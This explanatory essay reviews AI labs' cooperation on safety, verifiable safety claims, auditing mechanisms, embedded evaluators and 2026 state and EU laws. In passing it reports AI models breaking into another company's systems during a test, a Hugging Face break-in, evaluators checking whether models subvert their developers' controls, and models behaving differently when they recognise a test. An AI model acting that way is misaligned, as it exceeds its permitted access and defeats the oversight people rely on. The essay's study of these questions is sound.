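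Two cases are too few to settle the question. Another possible explanation is that most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, so cooperation is harder for them than it was for the nuclear industry, even with a regulator.

### Joint safety work

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. The forum fits the paper's advice on joint research, but it began as a voluntary body without a regulator's backing, and in that respect it was closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

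In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This was a useful way to build trust because each company got evidence from its own staff instead of relying on a competitor's description of its models. The exercise was limited because the tests covered models already on sale, and neither company promised to hold back a future model if the other found something wrong.

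### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise goes beyond cooperation in the 2019 paper's sense, because OpenAI would stop competing. In the model, losing would be less bad for the other project, so it would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious, and how close they are to AGI, so a competitor could hardly plan around the promise.

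It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, sets out five principles without mentioning it, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but this prediction is weaker than the Charter's commitment. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the promise intact. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, so the company ought to say whether it still considers itself bound by the promise.

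### What companies say they will do if competitors are careless

Companies' safety policies give a more practical test of the 2019 argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model poses severe risks and what safeguards it needs. In April 2025, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

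Fortune (2025) reported understandable criticism of this clause. The clause reduces the disadvantage to OpenAI of being careful when others are not, since OpenAI can relax its rules if it starts to fall behind. It also makes public that one company's carelessness may lead to another's. The conditions limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company loosened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. An executive quoted by Semafor explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

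The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to "a collective action problem", the term Askell and colleagues used seven years earlier. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

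An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In these commitments, "highly capable" models are those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
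- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix has no firm commitment to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case that matters most to the 2019 argument. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover. It also admitted in July that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it had loosened its rule in anticipation of a race to the bottom. Anthropic may since have activated part of the policy, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk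 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November, citing the Financial Times.

Both companies are therefore unwilling to promise to accept all the disadvantages of being careful alone, as one would expect from the model. But these are the companies' own explanations, and they don't prove that competition was the real reason.

### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 fits the theory less well. After its models broke into another company's systems during a test, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. No competitor had agreed to do the same. Competitive pressure evidently does not always stop a company from pausing, at least after an embarrassing accident that could happen again.

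Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the model, this raises the payoff from being careful. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, and a company can become interested in a practice without paying for it. Amodei also calls the race to the bottom "very real".

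Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. Slowing AI development together is more ambitious than the cooperation Askell and colleagues had in mind, and harder to reconcile with antitrust law. The companies have also asked governments to intervene. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the laboratories together with "government interventions that shift incentives", which resemble the penalty in the worked example.

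At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold would be or what evidence a developer would need to pass.

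## Verifiable claims and ten ways to support them

### What makes a claim verifiable

A company that says its safeguards are adequate has to convince people who cannot see them, and the 2020 report is about how it could do so. Brundage and colleagues say a verifiable claim must be falsifiable and open to evidence. "We delete conversations after 30 days" qualifies because an inspector might find an older one, whereas "We take privacy seriously" is too vague for any discovery to show it to be false.

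More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles by 2020, but such principles are usually too abstract to count as verifiable claims. Publishing a principle is still useful because the company concedes that others may judge it by that standard. However, the principle is rarely specific enough to determine whether a particular decision complied.

Verification in this sense is looser than formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Nobody can prove that a company tested a model thoroughly, but records and interviews can make the claim more or less credible. Verification also doesn't require full transparency, because a company can show trade secrets or personal data to an auditor, who then tells everyone else whether the evidence supports the claim.

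Trustworthiness involves more than verifiable claims. A company could prove everything it says and still have bad values, ignore the people its systems affect, or offer them no remedy when something goes wrong.

### From principles to evidence

Brundage and colleagues begin by noting that ethics principles aren't binding and are often unclear in practice. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer is following its own principles, so they can't hold it to account when it isn't. Critics then accuse companies of ethics washing, or using ethical language to improve their reputation without changing what they do. This hurts honest companies too, because they have no good way to show that they keep to their principles.

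Brundage and colleagues propose that developers make claims precise enough for others to hold them to account, and adopt mechanisms, meaning any processes, systems or approaches that produce evidence about their behaviour. Regulators and customers could then make more specific demands, and competitors would have more reason to trust one another. The paper compares this with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions behind them, and a manufacturer's publicity about safety adds little.

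The argument works best for companies that expect to pass, because a company that expects to fail has a good reason to avoid precise claims that critics could use against it. Brundage and colleagues accept that regulation will be necessary to make developers provide evidence for important claims.

### An example

Suppose a company announces that independent experts tested its new model before release. One consultant may have spent an afternoon with an early version, or a large team may have spent a month with the finished product. The company could make four narrower claims instead:

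- The experts tested the version that customers now use.
- They chose their own tests, which covered hacking and help with biological weapons.
- They could read the model's reasoning and try it with its safeguards switched off.
- The company could correct factual errors in their report, but could not cut or delay it.

An auditor could check the version against the company's records and the last claim against the contract. OpenAI's account of testing its o3 model, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), is fairly good on versions, because outside assessors received early versions as well as final launch candidates. It is weaker on reporting, because OpenAI wrote that it reports the assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI.

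Even a precise claim can be about the wrong thing. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have prevented that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development. A claim that the model was "tested before release" could therefore have been true without the tests protecting Hugging Face.

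### The ten mechanisms

The report classifies the first four mechanisms below as institutional, the next three as software and the last three as hardware.

| Mechanism | Problem | Recommendation in 2020 | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Outsiders see too little to check claims | Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits | Assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
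| Red teaming | Developers overlook flaws that attackers could exploit | Run exercises and share methods | Outside teams test leading models before release |
| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders gain little by reporting problems | Run pilot schemes | OpenAI and Anthropic have offered money for ways round some safeguards |
| Incident sharing | Disclosure is costly for the company that does it | Share more incidents, including through joint channels | California requires reports of critical incidents |
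| Audit trails | Developers keep no traceable log of design and operation | Write logging standards for safety-critical uses | EU logging duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Interpretability | People cannot see why a model gives its answers | Fund research that helps risk assessment and audits | Goodfire is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Few developers have the skills, and standards are lacking | Share tools and measure them against common standards | Google has released a language model trained with differential privacy |
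| Secure hardware | Specialised AI chips lack the protected areas of ordinary processors | Develop security features for AI chips | Nvidia sells AI chips with such features |
| High-precision compute measurement | Companies have no standard way to report computing power | Measure one project in great detail | EU law uses training compute to identify models that need extra scrutiny |
| Compute for academia | Academics lack the computing power to check companies' claims | Increase public funding | The US and UK have public schemes for researchers |

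Most of the recommendations are cautious requests for pilots and research. On auditing, Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force, and companies and legislators have since gone well beyond that.

### How the mechanisms produce evidence

An audit is a structured check of an organisation's conduct against principles, rules or norms. The auditor sees confidential material and publishes a conclusion, so the public must rely largely on the auditor's word. The value of that word depends on the auditor's skill, honesty and access. An auditor who sees only what the company selects may miss an entire project. Measuring computing power would help, because an auditor could notice that a company has much more than its declared projects used.

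Red teaming means looking for a system's flaws by adopting an attacker's mindset. It gives outsiders some evidence if they know how well the team did its work, but the existence of a red team alone shows little. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes letting outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered risks including deception and offensive hacking. Brundage and colleagues wanted red teams from different companies to work together, though they warned that the teams might then all look for the same flaws.

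Incident sharing lets outsiders learn what can go wrong and ask developers better questions. An incident is undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that caused or could have caused harm. Sharing is hard to encourage because reporting an incident embarrasses the company, and the lessons mostly benefit others.

Suppose six companies have one incident each. A company loses 10 by reporting its incident, and each of the other five gains 4 from the report. If all six report, each gains 20 from the others and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. But any one of them could avoid the loss by keeping quiet and still read the others' reports. If they all reason this way, none of them reports.

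Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral body could collect incident reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the companies' names. That would make reporting less risky for companies, though readers could often guess who was involved because there are so few leading developers. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company that reports few incidents is safe or just bad at reporting them.

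Secure hardware can let customers check what software a computer is running without relying on the operator's word. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program and its data even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. In remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a measurement of the software it is running, and a customer elsewhere checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. A cloud company could use this to show that it is running the model a customer paid for and not a cheaper one.

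The evidence is reliable only if the assumptions behind the chip hold, and researchers have sometimes broken them. Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it is safe. Protection can also slow training and reduce accuracy. In one experiment that Brundage and colleagues cite, training an image model in an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%.

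### Auditing since 2020

Brundage's non-profit, AVERI, exists largely to promote third-party auditing, the first mechanism in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defined such auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also judge a company's practices against relevant standards. This goes beyond checking claims, since a company could keep all its promises and still fall short of those standards.

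The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 covers a single system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. It matches best practice in early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. The paper also calls for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, monitoring would be continuous and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

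Evaluators' access improved quickly during the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic, and Altman then promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic began giving METR that access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic had more control over an earlier METR review. It could have blocked publication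 altogether, although it made no redactions, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

The new arrangement soon produced a partial disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The publication of this disagreement suggests that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity.

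However, readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list much of what was missing.

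OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models subvert their developers' controls |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
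| Goodfire | Analyses the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The terms come from the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions limit its report. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

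The rule on employees matters because employees often know which tests a company skipped. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but seems right to conclude that it falls short of Altman's promise.

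OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules last year.

### Legal duties

Governments have started to make some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks too, and to report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, so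 damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. The Next Web reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

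The 2020 report's influence on these developments is uncertain. Its link to AVERI is strong, since seven people, including Brundage, co-wrote both the report and *Frontier AI Auditing*. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was one of the report's OpenAI authors. The evidence that the report influenced the embedded assessors is weaker. Amodei cited bank supervision as their precedent. Apollo Research wants assessors to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, which is very close to the 2020 idea, but in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it credits auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. The state laws and the AI Act resemble parts of the report, but that does not show that their drafters relied on it.

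### Objections

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most important claims are hard to check. Narrow claims are easier to verify, but the public cares more about broad ones. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in a dataset, is a good example. Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing question and tells everyone to toss a coin. Those who get heads answer honestly, and those who get tails toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If 35% say yes, about 25 points come from people whose second toss was heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true figure is about 20%, but nobody can tell whether any particular yes was honest.

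The mathematics guarantees only that the results reveal little about whether someone took part or what they answered. A study could still show that smokers run a high risk of cancer, which reveals something about a smoker who never took part. Many people would expect a promise that "your privacy is safe" to rule that out.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the focus on verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that outsiders should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it. This is a good objection to auditing vague claims, but precise claims about access or monitoring are still worth checking in the meantime. It also makes Anthropic's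 redactions seem a more serious problem, because they force readers to rely on METR's judgement. Test results are also weaker evidence when a model shows signs of recognising a test, since it may behave differently elsewhere.

Auditors may depend on the companies they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore has less of a financial conflict than most accountants, who charge their clients, but it still needs companies to invite it back. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends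 disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A legal duty like the one in Illinois would also help. A company could then no longer avoid scrutiny by ending a voluntary arrangement, although it might still look for a lenient auditor.

Voluntary audits can also become a more sophisticated kind of ethics washing. A company that invites respected evaluators but restricts what they see gains some of their credibility at little risk. Giving evaluators the right to publish the limits of their assessment offers partial protection, but only if somebody acts on what they publish. Brundage and colleagues warn that customers may never demand evidence, and that people harmed by a system may lack the power to change anything even after someone proves a company's claim false.
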